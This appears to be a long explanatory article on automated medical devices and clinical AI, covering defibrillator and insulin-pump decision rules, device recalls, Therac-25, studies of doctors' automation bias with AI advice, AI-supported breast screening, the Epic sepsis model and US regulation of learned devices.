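A patient whose heart has stopped pumping loses consciousness within seconds, so an implanted defibrillator can't wait for people to work out what went wrong, as a stock exchange can when it halts trading for 15 minutes. It diagnoses the rhythm and delivers a shock without anyone's approval. An automated insulin pump has more time, but it adjusts the dose every few minutes, day and night, which few patients could do by hand. Both devices are closed loops, meaning they adjust treatment automatically in response to sensor readings. Defibrillators follow fixed rules, and most insulin systems calculate doses from a mathematical model of the patient's glucose rather than with a trained neural network.

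### How a defibrillator decides to shock

In ventricular fibrillation, the heart's lower chambers, the ventricles, quiver and pump almost no blood. About 90 percent of patients survive if shocked within the first minute, about 50 percent at five minutes and 10 percent at around ten, according to figures in *LDIAED*, a paper on software for portable defibrillators. An ambulance rarely arrives in time. An implanted defibrillator sits under the skin of the chest, usually with a wire into the right ventricle that senses the heartbeat and delivers the shock.

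Zanker, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Tachycardia detection in ICDs by Boston Scientific*, describe how their own company's defibrillators detect a fast heart rhythm. The device measures the time from each beat to the next. At a threshold of 200 beats a minute, any interval shorter than 300 milliseconds counts as fast. When eight of the last ten intervals are fast, a timer starts. It keeps running as long as at least six of the last ten are fast, so it doesn't restart if the device misses a few beats. This helps because the electrical signals in fibrillation can be small and irregular.

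A fast heartbeat may also be harmless. It could come from climbing stairs, or from atrial fibrillation, a disorder of the upper chambers that a shock to the ventricles is not meant to treat. When the timer runs out, the device can therefore make several checks:

| Check | Suggests a dangerous rhythm | Suggests a rhythm to leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | The rate jumped suddenly | It rose gradually, as in exercise |
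| Regularity | Beats are evenly spaced | Spacing varies, as in atrial fibrillation |
| Shape of the signal | Differs from a stored normal beat | Matches the stored beat |
| Upper and lower chambers | The ventricles are beating faster | The ventricles are not beating faster |

The defibrillator's rules favour treatment when the evidence is incomplete. If the ventricles are beating faster than the upper chambers, the device treats the rhythm whatever the other checks show. If it has no stored normal beat for comparison, it assumes the signal doesn't match. Doctors can also set a second timer that overrides a decision to withhold treatment if the fast rate continues.

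For some rhythms, the device first tries a burst of rapid pacing, which is usually painless. Otherwise it charges a capacitor for a shock. In a trial described in *State of the art of ICD programming*, charging took a median of 3.3 seconds. At 240 beats a minute, eight beats take two seconds, so with a 2.5-second timer and 3.3 seconds of charging, the shock would come after about eight seconds.

Doctors can set the device to check the rhythm again before it delivers the shock, in case the fast rhythm has stopped. *Inappropriate ICD Shocks* describes a 62-year-old man whose defibrillator counted 12 fast intervals and began charging. The fast rhythm stopped by itself, but the device still gave him a 36-joule shock.

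### MADIT-RIT and the value of waiting

Shocks for harmless rhythms are painful and frightening, and patients who receive them tend to have worse health and quality of life. For years, doctors still set defibrillators to act quickly, because a missed fibrillation can kill. But many fast rhythms end without treatment. In the trial that measured charging times, 34 percent of the fast episodes in one group stopped while the capacitor was charging.

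The MADIT-RIT trial, which Arthur Moss and colleagues published in 2012, tested whether defibrillators should wait longer before treating or act only at higher heart rates. They randomly assigned 1,500 high-risk patients who had not yet had a life-threatening arrhythmia to three groups and followed them for an average of 1.4 years. The times below are the waits before treatment begins, and the last two columns compare each group with the conventional one.

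| Setting | 170–199 beats a minute | 200–249 | 250 and above | First inappropriate treatment | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2.5 s | 1 s | 1 s | | |
| High-rate | No treatment | 2.5 s | 2.5 s | 79% lower rate | 55% lower rate |
| Delayed | 60 s | 12 s | 2.5 s | 76% lower rate | 44% lower rate |

The reduction in inappropriate treatment (pacing as well as shocks) is well established, but the effect on deaths is less certain. The 95 percent confidence interval for the high-rate setting runs from a 15 percent to a 76 percent reduction in deaths, and the interval for the delayed setting runs from a 70 percent reduction to a 2 percent increase.

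It is also unclear why fewer patients died. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) calls the results hypothesis-generating and suggests that the pacing itself may do harm. Patients on the new settings received less treatment for genuine ventricular arrhythmias but did not have worse outcomes, which suggests that many of the slower arrhythmias would have ended without treatment.

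If survival falls from 90 to 50 percent between the first and fifth minutes of a real fibrillation, waiting ten extra seconds lowers it by roughly 1.7 percentage points. The delay can still be worthwhile if most of the episodes that trigger the device are harmless or brief. In an editorial quoted by Stuart, in *AHA*, the cardiologist Bruce Wilkoff advised doctors to wait for certainty, accepting that this would lead to "systematic underdetection of some important arrhythmias".

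### When the defibrillator does not act

*Failure to Treat Life-Threatening Ventricular Tachyarrhythmias in Contemporary Implantable Cardioverter–Defibrillators* (Thøgersen, Larsen and colleagues, 2017) describes ten patients at four institutions whose defibrillators worked normally but did not treat fibrillation in time. Five of them died. In the study period, fibrillation that went untreated despite the recommended settings accounted for 11 percent of all deaths and 56 percent of sudden deaths.

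Experts had recommended similar thresholds for every manufacturer's devices, although for some makers those thresholds were higher than any tested in trials. The new settings and each maker's other rules were sensible separately, but together they could prevent a shock. Some devices ended an episode too readily after failing to detect a few beats, and others treated only regular rhythms.

In *2019 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS focused update to 2015 expert consensus statement*, Stiles, Fauchier and colleagues (2020) revised the recommended settings for each manufacturer's devices and warned against giving too much weight to individual failures. Doctors record a missed fibrillation in detail, but a patient whose device rightly does nothing never learns that a shock was avoided. The warning is fair for estimates of how often failures happen, but only the detailed records could reveal how the rules interacted.

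Manufacturers have tried to reduce the conflict between the two errors by improving the signal. *Utility of using far‐field R‐wave signals* (Okubo, Matsuzaki and colleagues, 2024) describes an Abbott feature that uses a second, wider electrical view of the heart when the main signal is too weak. A newer defibrillator, whose wire lies outside the heart and blood vessels, sometimes mistook signals from the upper chambers for beats in the lower chambers, so its maker added a check for this. *Real-World Experience With the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Through 1 Year* reports that 7.1 percent of patients had an inappropriate shock within a year after the change, compared with 9.8 percent in an earlier trial. Better implantation and different patients may explain part of the improvement.

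### The insulin loop

People with type 1 diabetes make no insulin and have to replace it throughout the day. Too much insulin can lower their blood glucose until they lose consciousness or die. Too little causes glucose to rise, and after several hours without any insulin, their blood can become dangerously acidic (ketoacidosis).

In an automated system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes and sends the reading to an algorithm in the pump or on a phone. Many of these algorithms use model predictive control. They predict glucose over the next few hours under different doses, accounting for insulin that is still active, and choose the doses that keep predicted glucose closest to the target. The pump delivers only the first of these doses, and the algorithm recalculates when the next reading arrives.

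The insulin pump's algorithm can act by itself only within limits. It stops or reduces insulin if it predicts low glucose, and it can give only a limited amount at a time. If glucose readings stop arriving, the pump returns to a background rate that the patient or doctor has set.

Meals are the main obstacle to full automation. Food can raise glucose within minutes, while injected insulin takes about an hour to reach its full effect. If the algorithm waits for glucose to rise, the insulin acts too late, and a large dose may still be lowering glucose after the meal has been absorbed. Most commercial systems are therefore hybrid and need the patient to announce each meal and estimate its carbohydrate. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*, a 2026 review, points out that people often guess wrong or forget.

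### One dose and two wrong readings

For an announced meal, a pump typically calculates

dose = carbohydrate ÷ C + (glucose − target) ÷ S − active insulin,

where C is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers and S is how far one unit lowers glucose. Suppose a patient is about to eat 60 grams, with C at 10 grams and S at 50 mg/dL. Glucose is 180 mg/dL, the target is 110, and 0.4 units from an earlier dose are still active. The dose is

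60 ÷ 10 + (180 − 110) ÷ 50 − 0.4 = 6 + 1.4 − 0.4 = 7 units.

The table shows what happens if the sensor is wrong by 50 mg/dL and nobody corrects the dose.

| Sensor reading | Dose | Glucose once the meal and insulin have taken effect |
|---|---|---|
| 130 (too low) | 6 units | 160 |
| 180 (correct) | 7 units | 110 |
| 230 (too high) | 8 units | 60 |

The usual target range is 70 to 180 mg/dL, so the falsely low reading does little harm here, while the falsely high one leaves the patient with dangerously low glucose. If later readings are correct, the algorithm can deliver a missing unit of insulin at once, but it can't remove an extra one. At a background rate of one unit an hour, the pump has to stop for an hour to offset the extra unit, and the patient may have to eat sugar.

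A lasting error is harder to correct. If the sensor always reads 50 too low, the loop will hold the reading at 110 and the patient's real glucose at about 160. If the error is 100, real glucose will settle near 210, while the display still shows the target of 110.

### From hybrid to fully closed loops

*Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2019) did most to establish hybrid systems. The trial assigned 112 patients to the closed-loop system Control-IQ and 56 to a pump and sensor without automation. Both groups had sensors, so the comparison isolated the effect of the algorithm. After six months, the closed-loop group spent 71 percent of the time in the target glucose range, about 2.6 hours a day more than at the start, while the control group had hardly changed. No patient in either group had a severe episode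 of low glucose, though one in the closed-loop group had ketoacidosis.

Fully closed systems do not require patients to announce meals. In a trial of 26 adults with type 2 diabetes on dialysis, such a system raised time in range from 37.7 to 52.8 percent, according to *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes*. That is about 3.6 more hours a day, but patients were still outside the range almost half the time. The only severe episode of low glucose in the closed-loop period happened when the algorithm was not running.

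Results in type 1 diabetes look better but come from easier conditions. *Fully closed-loop systems*, a 2026 article, describes a camp where 16 adolescents used an open-source algorithm for three days with exact carbohydrate counts, three with rough meal announcements and three with no announcements. Average time in range was 79.9 to 83.3 percent in all three modes. The study was too small to show that announcements make no difference, and life is more regular at a supervised camp than at home.

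The COYOTE trial should provide better evidence. Under its protocol, *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of fully closed-loop insulin delivery*, 244 adults with type 2 diabetes are to use either a fully closed loop or their usual treatment with a glucose sensor for 26 weeks.

### Faulty sensors and faulty apps

In November 2025, Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors could give falsely low readings for long periods. The FDA said this could lead people to eat too much carbohydrate or to skip or delay insulin. By 14 November, Abbott had reported 736 serious injuries and seven deaths potentially linked to the fault. The correction affected about 3 million sensors in the United States, but only 57 of the injuries and none of the deaths occurred there, according to epocrates' *Abbott flags risk of inaccurate low glucose readings* (2025). Cardiovascular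 Business' *FDA shares update about CGM sensor recalls* reports that this injury count later rose to 860.

Patients who feel well may doubt a low glucose reading and check it with a drop of blood. The algorithm usually has no second measurement, just as MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor. If a falsely low reading is low enough, the algorithm stops the insulin, and a patient with type 1 diabetes may develop ketoacidosis if nobody notices the error for several hours.

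Apps can fail in other ways. In 2023, Insulet corrected an Android app for its Omnipod 5 pump that could ignore a decimal point typed as the first character of a dose, so that ".5" became 5 units. In 2024, Tandem recalled a version of its iPhone app that kept crashing and restarting. Each restart made the app reconnect to the pump, and the repeated connections drained the pump's battery, which could make the pump shut down and stop delivering insulin. The dosing algorithm was not at fault. The FDA reported 224 injuries and no deaths.

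### Therac-25 and the missing interlock

Independent hardware can limit the damage from a software fault. The makers of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, relied on software instead. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that the machine gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, and that some of them died.

The Therac-25 could treat patients with a weak beam of electrons or aim a far stronger beam at a metal target to produce X-rays. If the strong beam came on without the target in place, it hit the patient directly. Earlier models had hardware interlocks that physically prevented this. The Therac-25's designers removed many of them and left the checks to software, as Computing Cases' *System Safety* explains. Because of one fault, an operator who corrected a typing mistake quickly enough could leave the machine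 with mismatched settings. The older Therac-20 had the same fault, but its interlocks blew a fuse and nobody was hurt.

The manufacturer later added a circuit that detected an unsafe level of radiation and stopped the beam after one pulse, whatever the software was doing. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson noted in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups too, so they are still not always independent.

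### Why these loops could be tested

An insulin algorithm receives mainly one number, the patient's glucose reading, while a driverless car's cameras can record an endless variety of scenes. The reading can be too high, too low, late or missing, and engineers can simulate all four cases. In 2008 the FDA accepted a computer simulator of 300 virtual patients, from the universities of Virginia and Padua, as a substitute for animal tests of insulin algorithms. A defibrillator receives a more complicated signal, but it too measures little besides the heart's electrical activity.

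The devices can also do only a few things. A defibrillator can pace, shock or wait, and an insulin pump can change only the flow of one drug. But the pump's reservoir may hold 200 units or more, which is enough to kill, so software limits on the dose are very important.

If the insulin algorithm stops, the pump can return to its preset background rate, which many patients used before they had the algorithm. This is safe as long as somebody notices the change. Defibrillators have no equivalent safe state, because doing nothing is fatal in fibrillation and a shock can be harmful in a normal rhythm. Their designers had to choose which error to risk, and a trial like MADIT-RIT could compare those choices by counting deaths.

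Trials are much weaker evidence about rare faults. In the trial by Brown and colleagues, 112 people used the closed loop for half a year, or 56 patient-years. None had severe low glucose, but by the rule of three, that shows with 95 percent confidence only that the rate is below 3 ÷ 56, or about 5.4 cases per 100 patients a year. This result is consistent with 5,000 cases a year among 100,000 users. The trial also couldn't test software that didn't exist yet. The Tandem pump whose battery the iPhone app drained in 2024 was running Control-IQ, the same system that had done so well in 2019.

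## Doctors who check an AI's advice

A defibrillator has to act within seconds, but a doctor who reads a scan or works out a diagnosis usually has minutes or hours, which is enough time to disagree with a program. Medicine is therefore a good place to study whether people catch a machine's mistakes when they have time. The programs in this section all have learned components, and in most cases a doctor makes the final decision.

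### Wrong advice in controlled trials

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary references. The researchers offered half the doctors unaltered recommendations and the other half recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases.

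Doctors who were offered the flawed recommendations scored 73.3 percent on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 percent for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7. This average probably understates the effect of reading a wrong answer, because only half the cases had errors and only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. If the errors harmed only the doctors who read them, those doctors lost roughly 14 ÷ (0.5 × 0.7) = 40 points per flawed case. The doctors had more than 12 minutes per case, so they had time to check the recommendations.

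Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Taro Shimizu, who study diagnostic reasoning, object that wrong information from any source would do this. The trial can't rule that out, because no group received the same wrong diagnosis from a colleague. It also had no group without advice, so it doesn't show that flawed AI advice is worse than no advice.

The objection matters for choosing a remedy, since a course about AI is unlikely to correct a general human weakness. It matters less for a safety case, because a maker's claim that doctors will catch its program's errors fails whether or not they would also have believed a colleague. A language model can also repeat the same mistake in many hospitals, while a colleague's mistake affects a few patients.

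Experience gives doctors some protection against an AI's wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort breast scans into the standard categories, which run from normal to highly suspicious. Each scan came with a category that an AI had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

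| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Even the very experienced readers, of whom there were only five, were wrong more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Experts did better in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, an experiment with nine readers in which the AI raised some false alarms. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it, while very experienced readers gave that rating 19 times either way. An expert can examine a false mark on a blood vessel and dismiss it, which may be easier than doubting a category given to a whole scan.

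### Warnings and reminders

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, preprint, June 2026) describes how the Pakistani team then tried to reduce the harm. The team gave 72 doctors trained in AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

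The result is encouraging but may not carry over to ordinary use, because the researchers planted the errors themselves. The rating was the average from three other language models, which have a good chance of spotting a planted error. They are more likely to share a mistake that ChatGPT makes by itself, because companies train these models on much the same text. If they did, the light would turn green for a wrong answer, which is a common-cause failure.

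Liu and Wu tested reminders of responsibility in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (2026). In their experiment, 96 doctors diagnosed each case themselves before seeing the AI's diagnosis. Telling doctors that they were fully responsible, which a maker could easily do in a manual, made no measurable difference, with 59.6 percent of final diagnoses correct against 59.2 percent in the control group. Telling them that they shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers made their confidence a less reliable guide to whether they were right. But when the reminders appeared at the moment a doctor and the AI disagreed, accuracy rose to 71.7 percent. Each group had only 24 doctors, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

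People also can't easily tell when AI has misled them. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, had 185 medical students rank possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Rankings improved for 65 students and got worse for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the other students did, so a high rating didn't show whether the AI had helped. To find out whether a program helps, a hospital has to measure its doctors' accuracy rather than rely on their opinions of the program.

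### Diagnosis as teamwork

Simply giving doctors a good model may not help either. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an earlier trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent on written cases and doctors without it scored 74 percent. The model alone scored 92 percent.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) used the same cases but changed how the doctor and the model worked together. Each analysed the case, and the model then compared the two analyses, pointed out disagreements and criticised both. The 70 doctors scored 75 percent with ordinary resources, 85 percent when the AI went first and 82 percent when the doctors did. The AI alone averaged 87 percent, which was not significantly different from either team. Working with the AI clearly raised the doctors' scores, but there is no sign that adding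 a doctor improved on the AI alone. Written cases may hide part of what doctors contribute, because somebody has already examined the patient and decided what to write down.

When the doctors went first, the AI's advice raised their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered them in 12. The AI's analysis was also less independent than intended. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared on the AI's list 48 percent of the time when the AI had seen them, and 3 percent when it had not. A second opinion that is influenced by the first is less likely to catch its errors, much as the backup computer at NATS could not catch a fault in software it shared with the main one.

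### Breast screening in Sweden

The best evidence of benefit comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial with real patients. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this standard reading or to a system in which a program first gave each scan a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read each low-scoring scan, and two read each high-scoring scan. About 90 percent of scans went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

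Radiologists using an AI program found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44 percent less reading. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that false positives did not increase.

Finding more cancers is reassuring only if the new arrangement doesn't miss others. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with the program and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept a rate up to 20 percent higher, and the interval's upper limit, 18 percent higher, is just inside that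 margin. The trial therefore shows that AI-supported screening is not much worse on this measure, and it may be better. Lund University announced "fewer missed cancer cases", which is true of the count (82 against 93), but chance could explain the difference.

The two results also leave unclear how many of the extra cancers needed treatment. With about 53,000 women in each group, the program led to roughly 74 more detections at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. The next round would probably have found many of the others, and catching them early may save lives. Some may never have caused harm, in which case the women had treatment they did not need. If most were early finds, the next round should find fewer cancers in the AI group. As Sánchez points out, the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses.

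MASAI tested radiologists and AI working together, so its results include the effect of any automation bias. If radiologists had often trusted a low score and overlooked a cancer, many of those cancers would have appeared within two years and been counted against the program. A non-randomised study of 463,094 women in Germany's screening programme found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, which is consistent with the trial. But at least one radiologist still read each scan in MASAI, and Gommers said in The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* that the results do not support replacing professionals with AI.

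### Colonoscopy after the AI is switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Programs that highlight possible growths on the screen help doctors find them. In one randomised trial of 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8 percent of patients when they used such a program, compared with 40.4 percent when they did not. Most of the gain was in small adenomas.

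*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors who had been using AI performed without it. Four Polish centres introduced AI at the end of 2021 but still did some colonoscopies without it. Doctors working without AI found adenomas in 28.4 percent of patients before the introduction and 22.4 percent afterwards. The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, according to HMP Global Learning Network.

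Skill decay could produce a drop like this, but the study can't show that it did. Doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI, and there was no comparison group of doctors who never had it. Anything else that changed at the same time, such as the mix of patients or the number of procedures a day, could have lowered detection. The analysis adjusted for patients' age and sex, but it could not adjust for differences that weren't recorded. The Hospitalist reports that detection fell at all four centres, though by very different amounts. A problem at a single hospital is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a change that affected all four is still possible.

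The time scale also raises doubts about whether the doctors lost skill. The study compared the three months before AI with the three months after, so skill that each doctor had built up over more than 2,000 colonoscopies would have had to fade quickly. The doctors may instead have searched less carefully because they had come to expect the program's help, a habit that would be easier to reverse. A trial could separate these explanations by giving AI to half of a group of doctors for a year and then testing all of them without it. The studies of airline pilots have a similar gap.

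Even if AI caused the whole drop, patients could still be better off with it. Suppose detection rises by 14 points when the program is on and falls by 6 when it is off. Patients then gain on average if the program runs in more than about 30 percent of procedures. The two figures come from different countries, so this threshold is only a rough guide. The concern is greatest for hospitals that have AI in only some rooms or whose program often breaks down.

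### The Epic sepsis alert

MASAI compared doctors working with AI to doctors working without it before most of Sweden adopted the arrangement. Hundreds of American hospitals installed a program for sepsis alerts before it had been tested this way. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can kill within hours or days, and early antibiotics save lives. Epic Systems, which supplies hospitals' electronic records, released the program in 2018. It calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff if the risk is high.

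Epic reported an accuracy of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, meaning the chance that it ranks a patient with sepsis above one without it. Random guessing would score 0.5. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) measured 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. At a threshold in Epic's recommended range, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67 percent, and raised alerts for 18 percent of all stays, according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. About one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three outside studies with more than 900,000 patients and found an accuracy of 0.65.

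Part of the gap arises because Epic defined sepsis using billing codes, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria. Karandeep Singh, who led the study, said that Epic "isn't wrong" in its own analysis but that its definition is not the one that matters to patients (University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the model could score well by flagging cases that someone had already noticed, too late for the alert to be useful.

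Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version beat the old one at every site. The table shows how it performed when each site set the threshold to catch 60 percent of cases.

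| Health system | Accuracy | Threshold score needed | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory, Atlanta | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Most flagged patients still did not have sepsis, because it is uncommon. Of every 1,000 patients in the Michigan analysis, about 41 had it, and the model flagged 25 of them. It also flagged 17 percent of the other 959, or 163 people. Counting repeat alerts for the same patient, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case that developed within the next 12 hours. Hospitals can silence the repeats, but that does not make the remaining alerts more accurate. Staff who see this many false alarms may learn to dismiss them, as Citigroup's trader did with his 711 warnings.

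The thresholds differ so much that a hospital can't safely copy another's setting. Michigan would catch far fewer than 60 percent of its cases if it used Emory's score of 37. Michigan also had no usable score for 30 percent of its sepsis patients, who met the criteria in the first hour, before a blood count was available.

Wong and colleagues did not study whether the second version saves lives. Its measured accuracy may also be slightly too high, because an alert can prompt a doctor to order the tests and antibiotics that then count as evidence of sepsis. In August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

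### Diagnosis without a doctor

If doctors often accept wrong advice, and a doctor working with an AI does no better than the AI alone, some decisions may not need a doctor. In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first device to make a diagnostic decision without a doctor's interpretation. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no result.

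In the main trial, with 900 people, the software detected 87.2 percent of those with more than mild disease and cleared 90.7 percent of those without it. If 200 of 1,000 patients had the disease, the software would refer 174 of them, miss 26, and send 74 people without it to a specialist unnecessarily. These errors are acceptable mainly because the disease usually develops slowly, so the next test can catch a missed case, and because many people with diabetes would otherwise have no eye test that year. Repeat testing protects patients less if the software misses the same kind of damage every time.

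The Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification in 2022 for ChestLink, which reports chest X-rays without a radiologist if it rates them as very likely to be normal, and leaves the others to people. This saves time because many X-rays are normal, but nobody checks the scans that the software clears. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that it misses a serious finding in fewer than one in 10,000 cleared scans would require people to check about 30,000 of them and find no such misses. Hospitals could do this with old scans whose outcomes they know.

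In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common medicines without a doctor's approval. The pilot excludes some drugs, including painkillers with a risk of addiction, and doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. Even if those 250 contain no serious error, the true rate of serious errors could be as high as about one in 83. That is weak evidence of safety for a service that may handle many thousands of renewals, so doctors should keep checking a random sample after the first 250. A bill introduced in Congress in 2025 would go further and let AI qualify as a prescriber if the state allows it and the FDA has authorised the software.

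The case for these renewals is that patients who run out of medicine also come to harm, and a busy doctor may approve a routine request in seconds. But a renewal is a chance to notice that a patient's kidneys are failing or that the drug is no longer needed. The software can detect either only if it asks the right questions and has the patient's latest test results.

### US rules for learned devices

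A maker that retrains a machine-learning device to improve it normally needs the FDA's permission for each significant change. Congress created an alternative in 2022, called a predetermined change control plan, and the FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it intends to make, how it will carry out and test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan with the device, the maker can release updates that follow the plan without a new application.

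Suppose a program reads scans from two brands of scanner and its developer wants to add a third. In the plan, the developer would state where the new scans will come from, how well the retrained program must perform on all three brands, and what happens if it fails. A plan can also cover adjustments for a single hospital, like those all four health systems made to Epic's second sepsis model. The developer can't use a plan to give the program a different purpose.

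Repeated testing is the weak point. If a retrained version that is no better than the old one has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, a maker who tries 20 such versions has a 64 percent chance that at least one passes (1 − 0.95²⁰). The maker therefore needs to refresh its test data and keep it away from the people who train the program.

Some software that advises doctors is exempt from device regulation. Under a 2016 law, a program is not a medical device if it does not analyse medical images or signals, advises a health professional rather than a patient, and lets the professional independently review the basis for its advice. The FDA's 2022 guidance expected exempt software to offer a list of options. In its January 2026 revision, the agency says it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate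 and the software meets the other conditions.

Software that gives time-critical advice remains regulated because a doctor in an emergency is unlikely to have time to review the reasons for the advice. For example, under the 2022 guidance, a software alarm for sepsis or stroke counted as a device. This is sensible because the maker must provide more evidence when the doctor can do less checking.

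For less urgent advice, the exemption depends on whether doctors can check the advice, not on whether they do. The doctors in Pakistan had time, training and other references, and their scores still fell by 14 points. A language model that suggests diagnoses from written notes could qualify for the exemption because doctors can check its suggestions in the same way. The FDA could ask makers who rely on the exemption to run a similar trial, with ordinary doctors and planted errors, and to publish how many errors the doctors caught.
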